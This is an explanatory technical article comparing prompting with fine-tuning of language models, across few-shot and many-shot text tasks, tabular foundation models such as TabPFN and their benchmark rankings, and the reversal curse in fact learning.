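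T0 won despite being one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3, but its developers had already fine-tuned it on a broad mixture of other tasks written as prompts. On the nine data sets it scored 66.9% with no examples at all, slightly more than GPT-3 scored with dozens. Training on the examples therefore added 5.5 points, and the rest of T0's score came from its earlier training. Liu and colleagues could not settle whether training beats prompting by putting the examples in T0's own prompt, because demonstrations lowered its accuracy.

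*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on the same models. These were seven sizes of OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, all trained on the same text. Each method got 16 examples, and the researchers repeated every test with ten random samples of examples. The main task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test data, the two methods did about equally well. With in-context learning, the largest model averaged 71.4% accuracy on a two-class version of the MNLI data set and 61.7% on a smaller data set called RTE.

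They also tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words even when one does not follow from the other. A model that has only learned to look for shared words fails on it. Fine-tuned OPT models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights scored 8 to 12 points higher on average than the same models when prompted. Earlier researchers had concluded that prompted models do better on such tests, but some of them had compared GPT-3 with a fine-tuned model one five-hundredth its size.

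At 30 billion weights this advantage disappeared. Fine-tuning tied with prompting after training on MNLI and was 2 points behind after training on RTE. Mosbach and colleagues still conclude that fine-tuning was better at this size. That conclusion appears to depend on which checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, they kept from each training run. The 8-to-12-point advantage and the tie both come from keeping the checkpoint that did best on ordinary data. Fine-tuning looks stronger with the checkpoint that did best on HANS itself, but someone with 16 labelled examples would not normally have a labelled challenge set to choose it with. The researchers did find that 50 labelled examples from the challenge set were enough to pick a good checkpoint.

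A fair comparison holds the model, its size, the examples and the tuning effort equal. Fine-tuning requires choosing settings such as the learning rate (the step size α) and the number of passes through the data. If researchers use a thousand extra labelled examples to choose these settings, a result reported "with 16 examples" actually used more than a thousand.

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, found a way around this. Suppose the shop has only 30 labelled messages. Setting ten aside to choose the learning rate would leave twenty for training. Their method instead uses every message first as a test and then as training data. The model predicts the category of the first message and trains on it, then predicts the second and trains on both, and so on to the thirtieth. The researchers ran this procedure for 15 combinations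 of learning rate and number of passes, and kept the one with the best average score on these predictions. With about 150 examples per task, a fine-tuned model with 9 billion weights scored 69.7% when they chose settings for each task, but 60.2% when they used one combination for every task.

### Where the curves cross

Bornschein and colleagues applied this procedure to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks that were difficult for language models in 2022. They reserved 100 examples of each task for testing, which left about 150 for learning for most tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Both" means fine-tuning on prompts that contain demonstrations and also including demonstrations at test time.

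| Examples | Method | 2 billion weights | 9 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Prompting | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| 30 | Fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| 30 | Both | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| About 150 | Prompting | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| About 150 | Fine-tuning | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| About 150 | Both | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

Prompting was 2 to 10 points ahead with 30 examples, but fine-tuning was 8 to 13 points ahead with 150. Drawing a straight line between the two measurements, on a logarithmic scale of examples, suggests that fine-tuning overtakes prompting at roughly 40 examples for the largest model, 45 for the middle one and 60 for the smallest. These are crude estimates for an average over 23 tasks. On individual tasks, fine-tuning often overtook prompting at between 10 and 100 examples.

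The curves cross because prompting the Gemma models worked no better with 150 examples available than with 30, even though the researchers report whichever number of demonstrations worked best. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a more capable Google model that they prompted but did not fine-tune, rose from 72.8% to 76.6%. Prompting may therefore stay competitive at larger numbers of examples with a model that makes better use of its context.

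Fine-tuning also started with a disadvantage in this experiment. The models received no written instructions, so a fine-tuned model had to learn even the form of the answer from its training examples. On a task with two possible answers, where random guessing would get about half right, the smallest model's accuracy averaged 1.4% over the course of fine-tuning, most likely because it was not answering in the expected form. The same model averaged 85.2% when its training prompts included demonstrations.

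The two methods were much closer on a second suite of 11 language tasks, most of them with 50 examples and none with more than 100. The largest Gemma model scored 82.5% when prompted and 82.6% when fine-tuned. The 9-billion-weight model scored 82.1% when prompted and 81.2% when fine-tuned, and the smallest scored 74.9% and 77.7%. Prompted accuracy often rose until 10 or 20 demonstrations and then levelled off.

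### Hundreds and thousands of demonstrations

Mosbach and colleagues could not test prompting with many examples, because 32 examples from RTE already overflowed OPT's 2,048-token context window. In 2024 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues used the longer window of Gemini 1.5 to prompt it with up to thousands of demonstrations, and improved on few-shot results in both classification and text generation. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) extended such tests to several open models and compared prompting with fine-tuning of the same base model, apparently for the first time with so many demonstrations.

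The benefit of adding demonstrations depends on the task. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found that additional demonstrations improved classification and summarisation but had no clear effect on translation or reasoning. They also separated tasks a model can do by finding the most similar demonstrations from tasks that require it to consider all of them. The best of the 12 models did well on the first group with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many models became much less accurate on the second group at only 16,000 tokens.

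The shop's messages probably belong to the first group. Banking77 is a larger version of the same problem, with customer questions to a bank sorted into 77 categories. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, put up to 5,390 of these questions, or 70 per category, into the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Accuracy rose steadily at first and reached 80.8% with 3,850 demonstrations and 82.3% with 5,390. The researchers call this a plateau, and the last gain of 1.5 points is smaller than the 2 to 3 points by which accuracy changed when they shuffled the demonstrations. However, 5,390 was the most that would fit in the 128,000-token window, so the experiment doesn't show how more demonstrations would have affected accuracy.

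Choosing demonstrations well improved accuracy more than adding more of them. Upasani and colleagues searched the labelled collection for the question in each category most similar to the new question. The resulting 77 demonstrations gave 83.4% accuracy, slightly more than 5,390 random ones. Adding more of the closest matches from each category lowered accuracy, to 67.4% at 70 per category. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that, for translation into languages with little written text, 50 demonstrations found by keyword search did as well as 250 random ones, and 250 did as well as 1,000. Selecting demonstrations this way shortens the prompt but does not reduce the labelling, because the search still requires a large labelled collection.

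On other tasks, accuracy falls after a certain number of examples. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, gave up to 1,300 worked mathematics problems to two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion weights. Both have context windows of a million tokens, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 900 examples. The larger model's accuracy dropped less. *AdapShot* (2026) reports earlier peaks in some cases. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% on a set of elementary science questions with 256 examples and 73% with 512. A Qwen2.5 model did best with 256 examples on a task that involved judging whether a sentence answers a question.

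Upasani and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, on a range of tasks with at most 32 demonstrations. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for reading comprehension and translation, where they measure overlap with a reference answer.

| Task | No demonstrations | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
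| Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| English to German translation (WMT16) | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

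The jump from 38.8% to 93.7% after four worked questions probably means that the model already knew the answers and needed to see how to write them, since the scoring accepted only exact matches. Four questions cannot have taught it much school science, and 28 more demonstrations brought no further improvement. Fact extraction kept improving as demonstrations were added, presumably because each new document can show another way of laying out the same information.

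Upasani and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism causes the levelling-off. An attention head's weights add up to one, so if ten demonstrations match the new question equally well, each contributes 10% of the head's output. If a thousand match equally well, each contributes 0.1%, and adding another makes practically no difference unless it contains something new. Less relevant demonstrations also receive some weight, so a very long prompt can dilute the useful ones. The researchers did not test this hypothesis by examining the heads.

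The number of examples a model can benefit from varies by model. The experiments that found sharp declines used open models of modest size. In the translation study, proprietary models benefited most from many demonstrations, while open models were inconsistent. The domain of the examples also mattered. Accuracy kept improving as sentences were added from Wikipedia, the source of the test, but levelled off or fell with sentences from the Bible.

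### Why the crossing point moves

The strongest result in favour of prompting comes from Hu and colleagues, who found that three demonstrations from the mathematics data set MagpieMath matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from the same set. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving and prompting got worse, so fine-tuning was more accurate beyond about 5,000 training examples. Bornschein and colleagues found this crossover at a few dozen examples.

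The difference probably arises because the models Hu and colleagues used could already do a lot of mathematics, so a few demonstrations only had to show which kind of answer was wanted. Fine-tuning has to teach the same thing through many small changes to the weights, and it can gain a lasting advantage only by improving the underlying skill, which takes much more data.

When the model lacks the skill a task requires, fine-tuning overtakes prompting after only a few examples, or prompting never works at all. In one task used by Bornschein and colleagues, the model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and must state at each digit whether the count so far is odd or even. With 300 demonstrations in the prompt, Gemma 2 27B got less than 2% of answers fully correct. Fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples, and fine-tuning on prompts that included demonstrations needed about 30. Fine-tuning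 also did much better than prompting on a navigation task with flipped "yes" and "no" labels.

Neither form of fine-tuning helped much with translation, which pretraining had already covered extensively. When Bornschein and colleagues used up to 1,000 sentence pairs to teach Gemma 2 27B to translate from English into Kurdish, combining the methods was only marginally better than prompting. For translation into English, any fine-tuning made the results slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the weight changes disturbed an already well-trained ability.

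Which method is more accurate also depends on how well the model learns from context. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, tested GPT-2 on 26 language tasks with 16 examples each. Demonstrations raised its accuracy only from 34.9% to 35.6%, while fine-tuning on the same examples raised it to 42.8%. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 16 demonstrations raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a much newer model, from 35.8% to 41.2%, while fine-tuning on the same number of examples raised it to 40.1%. The two models were tested on different tasks, which may also explain some of the difference.

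A larger model does not always favour prompting. In the Gemma experiments, prompting had its biggest lead at 30 examples in the smallest model, which did poorly with both methods. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) found equally irregular behaviour in five small models given 0 to 15 demonstrations. On MNLI, this time with all three classes, Llama 3.1 8B did best with one demonstration and Gemma 2 9B with 15. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, gave nearly every pair the same label after one demonstration and still did poorly with up to five, but with 15 it reached 80.7% and almost matched Gemma 2 9B.

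Gemma's best score of 80.9% was about one point higher than its score without demonstrations. Dikaios and colleagues compare it with published scores of 91.1% for DeBERTa and 92.2% for T5, two older models fine-tuned on MNLI's large training set. The models differ and the fine-tuned ones had vastly more examples, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, it suggests that supervised training can improve accuracy substantially on a task where demonstrations have almost stopped helping.

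The number of examples at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Bornschein and colleagues repeated their experiments on the 9-billion-weight Gemma model with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With 30 examples, LoRA raised the fine-tuned score from 52.8% to 59.1%, compared with 57.1% for prompting, so fine-tuning now overtook prompting at fewer than 30 examples instead of more than 30. With 150 examples, LoRA made almost no difference. A figure such as "40 examples" therefore applies only to a particular model, task and training recipe.

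### Methods that combine the two

The most direct combination is the one in the table of Gemma results. For the shop, each training sequence would contain several labelled messages followed by another message and its category. When a customer sends a new message, the program again puts labelled messages before it. The model is thus trained to use demonstrations on the same task it will perform.

Bornschein and colleagues call the result a fine-tuned in-context learner. On BIG-Bench Hard, it beat the better of the two separate methods by 8 to 18 points with 30 examples and by 9 to 17 with 150. On the 11 other language tasks, the gain was 3 to 7 points. With 150 examples, the 2-billion-weight model scored 67.5%, while a model over 13 times as large scored 64.2% with prompting. The method also depended less on tuning the settings for each task. Using the same settings for every task lowered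 the 9-billion-weight model's score by 1 point, compared with 9.5 points for ordinary fine-tuning.

This requires only a few demonstrations. In a test on eight of the tasks, the first demonstration improved accuracy the most, and accuracy levelled off or declined after about five. Demonstrations also seem to help even when they contain no new information. In the study of translation into low-resource languages, adding demonstrations to a fine-tuned model's prompt improved translation from English into Efik, a Nigerian language, even though the model had already trained on the collection they came from.

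If the demonstrations used in training always closely resemble the new case, the model may learn to copy one of their answers, because the copy is often nearly right. *Contrast Matters* (2026) gives examples from translation models trained this way. When they later received unrelated demonstrations, they copied one of the translations word for word instead of translating the new sentence. Mixing random, fairly similar and very similar demonstrations during training prevented this.

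Test-time training applies the same idea when there are only a handful of examples. Akyürek and colleagues developed this version for language models in 2025. With eight labelled messages, the program removes one and puts the other seven in the prompt in random order. It then adjusts the weights, through LoRA, so that the model predicts the missing label. It repeats this for each of the eight. If C₋ᵢ is the context without the i-th demonstration, the method looks for

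θ′ = argmin over θ of Σᵢ −ln P( yᵢ | C₋ᵢ, xᵢ; θ )

For a new message x, the model then uses the adjusted weights and all eight demonstrations to pick the y that maximises P( y | C, x; θ′ ). The model must not see the i-th demonstration while predicting that demonstration's label, since it could copy the answer.

Context Tuning, which Lu and colleagues introduced, leaves the weights alone and trains the context. The main version of the method starts from the keys and values that the model computes from the demonstrations, here called Z, and improves them by gradient descent:

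Z′ = argmin over Z of Σᵢ −ln P( yᵢ | Z₋ᵢ, xᵢ; θ₀ )

Before the first training step, the result is identical to ordinary prompting. After training, Z′ no longer corresponds exactly to any text. The procedure is hard to classify because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, as in-context learning does, but reduces a loss on labelled examples step by step, as supervised training does.

Lu and colleagues compared the methods on four benchmarks. ARC in this table is a collection of puzzles about coloured grids, unrelated to the school science questions of the same name. They first trained the model on 400 other ARC puzzles because it could not solve any otherwise. All scores are percentages.

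| Benchmark and model | Demonstrations | Prompting | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Test-time training | Context Tuning | Test-time training, then Context Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 language tasks, GPT-2 | 16 | 35.6 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 47.6 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 41.2 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 44.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Llama 3 8B | 10 | 50.4 | 51.7 | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| ARC, Llama 3.2 1B | Fewer than 4 on average | 13.3 | 13.5 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 25.8 |

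Each combined method beat both prompting and fine-tuning on every benchmark. Test-time training and Context Tuning scored nearly the same, but Context Tuning took at most half the training time. Using one after the other helped most on the GPT-2 tasks, by more than 3 points, and hardly at all on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

Context Tuning also beat prompting in larger, newer models. On BIG-Bench Hard, it scored 3 to 6 points higher than prompting in five models with 12 to 32 billion weights. The best of these, Qwen3-32B, went from 63.1% to 69.1%. Training on so few examples risks overfitting, so the method hides each demonstration while training on it and drops random tokens from the context. Without these two safeguards, it scored 40.2% on MMLU, a point below ordinary prompting.

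## Can in-context learning beat conventional methods on tables of data?

On tables with up to about 100,000 labelled rows, in-context learning now usually beats the best conventional methods. Most of the models that do this are tabular foundation models, not language models. They are transformers pretrained on tables, and each labelled row serves as a demonstration.

Suppose the shop has a table of 10,000 past orders, with columns such as price, product type and delivery time, and wants to predict which new orders customers will return. The conventional choice is gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts rows with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the price is above 50, and gives one prediction for each resulting group. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. The best-known programs for this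 are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. This is also supervised training, but it fits the trees' questions and predictions instead of a neural network's weights.

Both methods can learn from the same 10,000 orders, so this comparison is more direct than most on language tasks. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method, because the transformer has been pretrained and the trees have not.

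### How TabPFN works

TabPFN, the model that established this approach, was pretrained on about 100 million synthetic tables (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, *Nature*). Using synthetic data avoided privacy and copyright problems and ensured that no test data was included in pretraining.

Each table comes from a random causal model. The generator first picks a size and a difficulty, then draws a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. It computes the value at each node i from the node's direct causes and some random noise εᵢ:

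zᵢ = fᵢ( causes of zᵢ, εᵢ )

The function fᵢ may be a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that turns numbers into categories. To make one row, the generator feeds random numbers into the nodes that have no causes, then computes each remaining node from its causes. It picks some nodes as columns and one as the target, and leaves the rest hidden. It may then distort the columns, round them or delete some values, since real tables have such flaws.

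In a simple case, z₁ is a random number, z₂ is z₁² plus noise, and z₃ is "yes" if z₂ is above 2 and "no" otherwise. If z₁ = 1.5 and the noise is 0.1, then z₂ = 2.35 and z₃ is "yes". If the generator uses z₁ as the only input column and z₃ as the target, the labelled rows will pair numbers far from zero, positive or negative, with "yes", and numbers near zero with "no".

During pretraining, the researchers hid the targets of some rows in each table and trained the transformer to predict them using the remaining rows and their targets. Because the rule differed from table to table, the transformer could do well only by learning a general procedure for inferring a rule from labelled rows, rather than memorising one such as "large numbers mean yes". In the Bayesian account, it learns to approximate the best prediction for a new table drawn from the same generator.

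The shop would then give the finished model its 10,000 labelled orders together with the new ones. The model makes its predictions in a single forward pass, without changing its weights. Within each layer, every cell attends first to the other cells in its row and then to the same column in other rows. New orders can attend to the labelled orders but not to one another. With this design, rearranging the rows doesn't affect the predictions, whereas language models are sensitive to the sequence of their examples.

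### The 2025 test against tuned trees

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets (regression means predicting a number). None had more than 10,000 rows or 500 columns. They trained on 90% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. They allowed up to four hours for tuning the settings of the competing methods.

When scores were rescaled so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification with its default settings, and CatBoost averaged 0.822 after tuning. For regression, the scores were 0.923 and 0.875. Rescaling can make a small difference look large when all methods do about equally well. CatBoost also still won on some datasets. More tangibly, TabPFN matched the accuracy of an untuned CatBoost while using half as many training rows.

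TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification dataset for learning and prediction together, about 5,000 times faster than four hours of tuning. It ran on a graphics processor (GPU), which did not benefit the other methods. The 2.8 seconds exclude pretraining, which took two weeks on eight GPUs but is only done once. For tables larger than those tested, Hollmann and colleagues expected boosted trees to do better.

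### Larger tables and new rivals

The size limit has since risen quickly. The original TabPFN could handle up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. *TabPFN-2.5* (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns in November 2025. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) gives limits of a million rows and 6,000 columns for the version that Prior Labs, the company behind the model, released in September 2026.

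Part of this growth depended on a design change introduced by a rival model, TabICL. The TabPFN in the *Nature* paper keeps a separate vector for every cell throughout the network. TabICL first compresses each row into a single vector and then compares rows, which takes much less computation on a long table. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's second version can process tables with around a million rows in under 50 gigabytes of GPU memory. Without tuning, this version also beat a version of TabPFN-2.5 that had been fine-tuned on real data, tuned and combined into an ensemble. TabPFN-3 also compresses rows first, according to the review *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026).

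Better synthetic tables can improve results more than a better network. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changed both the network and the synthetic table generator of TabICLv2. The new generator accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in regression, partly because it no longer distorts the target values after computing them. In classification, most of the improvement came from the network.

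### Current standing on TabArena

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuously updated leaderboard based on 51 real datasets selected from 1,053 candidates. In its first results, foundation models for small data and other neural networks did about as well as boosted trees or better.

The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. It compares every pair of methods on the same datasets and fits ratings to the results, with an untuned random forest (an older method that averages many independent decision trees) fixed at 1,000. On the usual Elo scale, a method that leads another by d points should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

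The table gives ratings from October 2026, as listed by Cheng and colleagues. BeyondArena is a harder benchmark with 142 datasets, some of them much larger. An untuned XGBoost has a rating of 1,000 on BeyondArena, so ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Model | How it learns a new table | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular-L | In context | 1,957 | 1,429 |
| LimiX-2 | In context | 1,948 | 1,289 |
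| TabPFN-3.5 | In context | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| TabPFN-3 | In context | 1,626 | 1,233 |
| TabICLv2 | In context | 1,561 | 1,170 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | Training, tuning and ensembling | 1,476 | 1,225 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | Training, tuning and ensembling | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Training, tuning and ensembling | 1,359 | 1,113 |

LightGBM, the highest-rated of the boosted trees, came 25th out of 99 entries on TabArena. Its rating is 547 points below Kumo Tabular-L's, so it would be expected to win only about 4% of their comparisons. The order at the top is less certain. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kumo Tabular-L and LimiX-2 have an almost even record against each other and widely overlapping confidence intervals. Kumo Tabular-L predicts about 36 times faster than LimiX-2.

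TabArena is not fully independent of the companies whose models it ranks. Two of its four maintainers are affiliated with Prior Labs, and a third is a co-author of both TabICLv2 and Kumo Tabular. A lot of money also depends on such rankings. According to the University of Freiburg's *From a Nature paper to a billion-dollar investment by SAP*, the software company SAP will acquire Prior Labs and invest more than a billion euros over four years. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, published in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, reports no sign of foul play but says independent evaluation would be preferable, and suggests another benchmark, TALENT. In a test run by its own developers, Kumo Tabular-L also came first on 261 TALENT datasets, ahead of 25 models that had been tuned separately for each dataset.

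### Teaching a language model to learn from tables

A general language model can also read a table as text, but its accuracy often stops improving after a few rows. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, tried to fix this with further pretraining. They used LoRA to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on prediction tasks from about 3 million random causal models. They generated these tasks, each with up to 1,024 demonstrations, using TabICL's code.

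Describing each row in ordinary prose would fill the context window too quickly, so the researchers wrote each one as a short line such as `412,87,655|1`, with the label after the bar. They converted all numbers to whole numbers from 0 to 999, which some language models read as single tokens. Using whole numbers also prevents a common error in which a model takes 1.11 to be larger than 1.9 because 11 is larger than 9. Each prompt also contained up to 50 unlabelled rows for the model to classify in one answer.

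Training directly on such tasks can fail because the pattern in some tables is too weak to find. The researchers therefore started with a random forest as a teacher. They skipped tables on which it did no better than chance, and at first kept only the test rows it classified correctly. After this warm-up, the model also had to predict rows the forest had misclassified.

The resulting model's accuracy rose steadily as the number of demonstrations increased from 8 to 1,024. With many demonstrations, it beat other language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, by an average of about 15% on tables from fields such as finance and medicine. It kept its general abilities, scoring 75.4% on the MMLU knowledge test.

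With 8 to 512 demonstrations, its accuracy was on average within 2% of a random forest's. That is a modest standard, since the best tabular foundation models are more than 900 points ahead of an untuned random forest on TabArena. A language model has the advantage that it can use text in the columns and knowledge of what the columns mean. Dong, Zhang and colleagues left out the column names and task descriptions to make the comparison with conventional methods fair, so their tests do not measure how much that knowledge would add.

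### Where conventional training still wins

Tree models are much faster than TabPFN when predictions are made one at a time. With 10,000 labelled rows and 10 columns, the TabPFN in the *Nature* paper took 0.2 seconds to make one prediction on a GPU, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. A trained tree only needs to run the new row through its splits, while TabPFN also has to use the labelled rows.

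Developers reduce this computation by processing the labelled rows once and storing the resulting keys and values. For a table of that size, this shortened TabPFN's core computation on an ordinary processor from 32 seconds to 0.1. Prior Labs also offers a smaller model, TabPFN-3.5-Fast, which runs up to six times faster than the main one but is slightly less accurate. *Localized TabICLv2* (Guta, 2026) took another approach, giving the model only the labelled rows most similar to each new case. After further fine-tuning, the model kept 98.6% of its accuracy and answered single queries about 249 times faster.

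Very large tables are a problem for the accuracy of in-context learning as well as for the computation it needs. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), which introduced BeyondArena, found that TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 fell far behind conventional models on the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 training rows. Results on hospital data were similar. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored 0.819 on the intensive-care records in the MIMIC database and TabPFN-3 scored 0.792, where 1 is perfect. On a small diabetes dataset, TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 and XGBoost scored 0.828, a difference within the margin of error.

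This weakness is partly due to the length of the tables used in pretraining. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues pretrained Kumo Tabular-L in three stages, on progressively longer tables. After the first stage, which used tables of 1,024 rows, the model matched the finished version on datasets with up to about 1,000 training rows. After the second, which used tables of up to 10,240 rows, it matched the finished version on datasets with up to about 10,000. The third stage used tables of up to 60,000 rows. On real tables with more than 200,000 rows, the model makes several passes and uses a sample of only 200,000 rows in each.

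Conventional training also does better when new cases come from a different source. If the shop opens in a new country, its old orders may be a poor guide to the new customers. BeyondArena imitates this with grouped datasets, in which all rows from one source, such as a country or hospital, go into either the training data or the test data. Of the dataset properties that Purucker and colleagues examined, only grouping and having more than 100,000 training rows significantly hurt the foundation models' ranking. Dataset size may explain why the models had also seemed weak at predicting later cases from earlier ones, since 57% of the datasets of this kind were very large, compared with 8% of the others.

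Prior Labs responded by adding synthetic tables whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows to TabPFN-3.5's pretraining. On BeyondArena datasets with up to 100,000 rows, the new model matched the best conventional methods on grouped data. However, on some of these datasets Prior Labs gave the model each row's group, which the benchmark normally hides. When the larger datasets were included, tuned neural networks still did better than TabPFN-3.5 on grouped data. Kumo Tabular-L, the overall leader on BeyondArena, also has its lowest ranks on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows.

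## Do the two methods draw different lessons from the same examples?

The two methods can be equally accurate on new cases that resemble the examples and still differ on questions that the examples answer only indirectly. The difference is clearest with facts. A capable language model can usually reverse or combine facts in its prompt, but it often fails to do so with facts it learned through fine-tuning. When the examples illustrate a pattern rather than state facts, neither method is consistently better on unfamiliar cases.

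### Facts learned in one direction

A model fine-tuned on the sentence "A is B's mother" may fail to answer "Who is B's mother?", yet answer correctly when the sentence is in its prompt. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this failure with invented celebrities, so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. For example, one training sentence stated that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for 30 of the celebrities and always after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The training data also included 30 celebrities described in both orders, as examples of how such sentences can be reversed.

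The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the largest GPT-3 model. In the last column, the model had no fine-tuning and its prompt included the sentence.

| Order in the sentence | Fine-tuned, question in the same order | Fine-tuned, question in reverse order | Sentence in the prompt, question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |

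The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. In the reverse direction, the fine-tuned models gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Changing the model's size, adding data or switching to Llama did not help. However, the last column comes from an easier test, because the prompt contained three worked examples of reversal and the one relevant sentence just before the question, while the fine-tuned model had to recall one of 90 people.

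Berglund and colleagues suggest that the failure comes from the next-token prediction objective. Training on "A is B" lowers −ln P(B | A), the loss on B when A comes first. It doesn't train the model to predict A from B, so gradient descent doesn't directly lower −ln P(A | B). *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer, showing that after training only on facts in the "A is B" order, the weights that would lead from B back to A are exactly zero.

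*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested the explanation by changing what the model has to predict. With ordinary fine-tuning, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights scored near 0% on reversed facts. The researchers then added a copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence, so that the model sometimes had to work out A from B. This raised its score on the invented celebrities to 45%, but the score fell back to zero when they never hid A. Even in the successful models, the two directions of a fact had very different internal activations, as if the model had stored two separate facts.

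Training in both directions is an older remedy. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every text twice, the second time with its word order reversed but names kept intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also found that models exposed to both orders are almost equally accurate in the two directions. It concludes that the models understand inverse relations and that the problem is their left-to-right training.

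Pretraining seems to leave the same gap. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they did not know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

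Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison fairer by giving both methods the same documents. They compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a whole data set with putting that data set in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only a random eighth in the prompt, because many facts occurred more than once and very long prompts made the model perform worse.

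In a test using Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model had to choose which of four names matched a description. With all the training sentences in its prompt, it was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, although random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this preference as well as its failure to learn the link from description to name.

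The other tests used made-up words. In one, the model learned 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to decide whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. In-context learning was again better, but by a smaller margin. Another test used 69 syllogisms. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", for example, the model had to choose "All troff are yomp" from six possible statements. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because word associations alone lead to the right answer in some syllogisms, but in-context learning did much better.

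The largest test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The articles stated real-world facts using invented words, such as "gruds" for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded. In-context learning did better at reversing these facts and at combining them, for example to conclude that gruds are rony. It had almost no advantage on categories for which the articles stated only one fact.

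Fine-tuned models also reversed some facts in this test, scoring above chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped the models make the connection. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may be unable to reverse the sentence, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it may still associate eagles with birds. The reversal failure is therefore worst for isolated facts.

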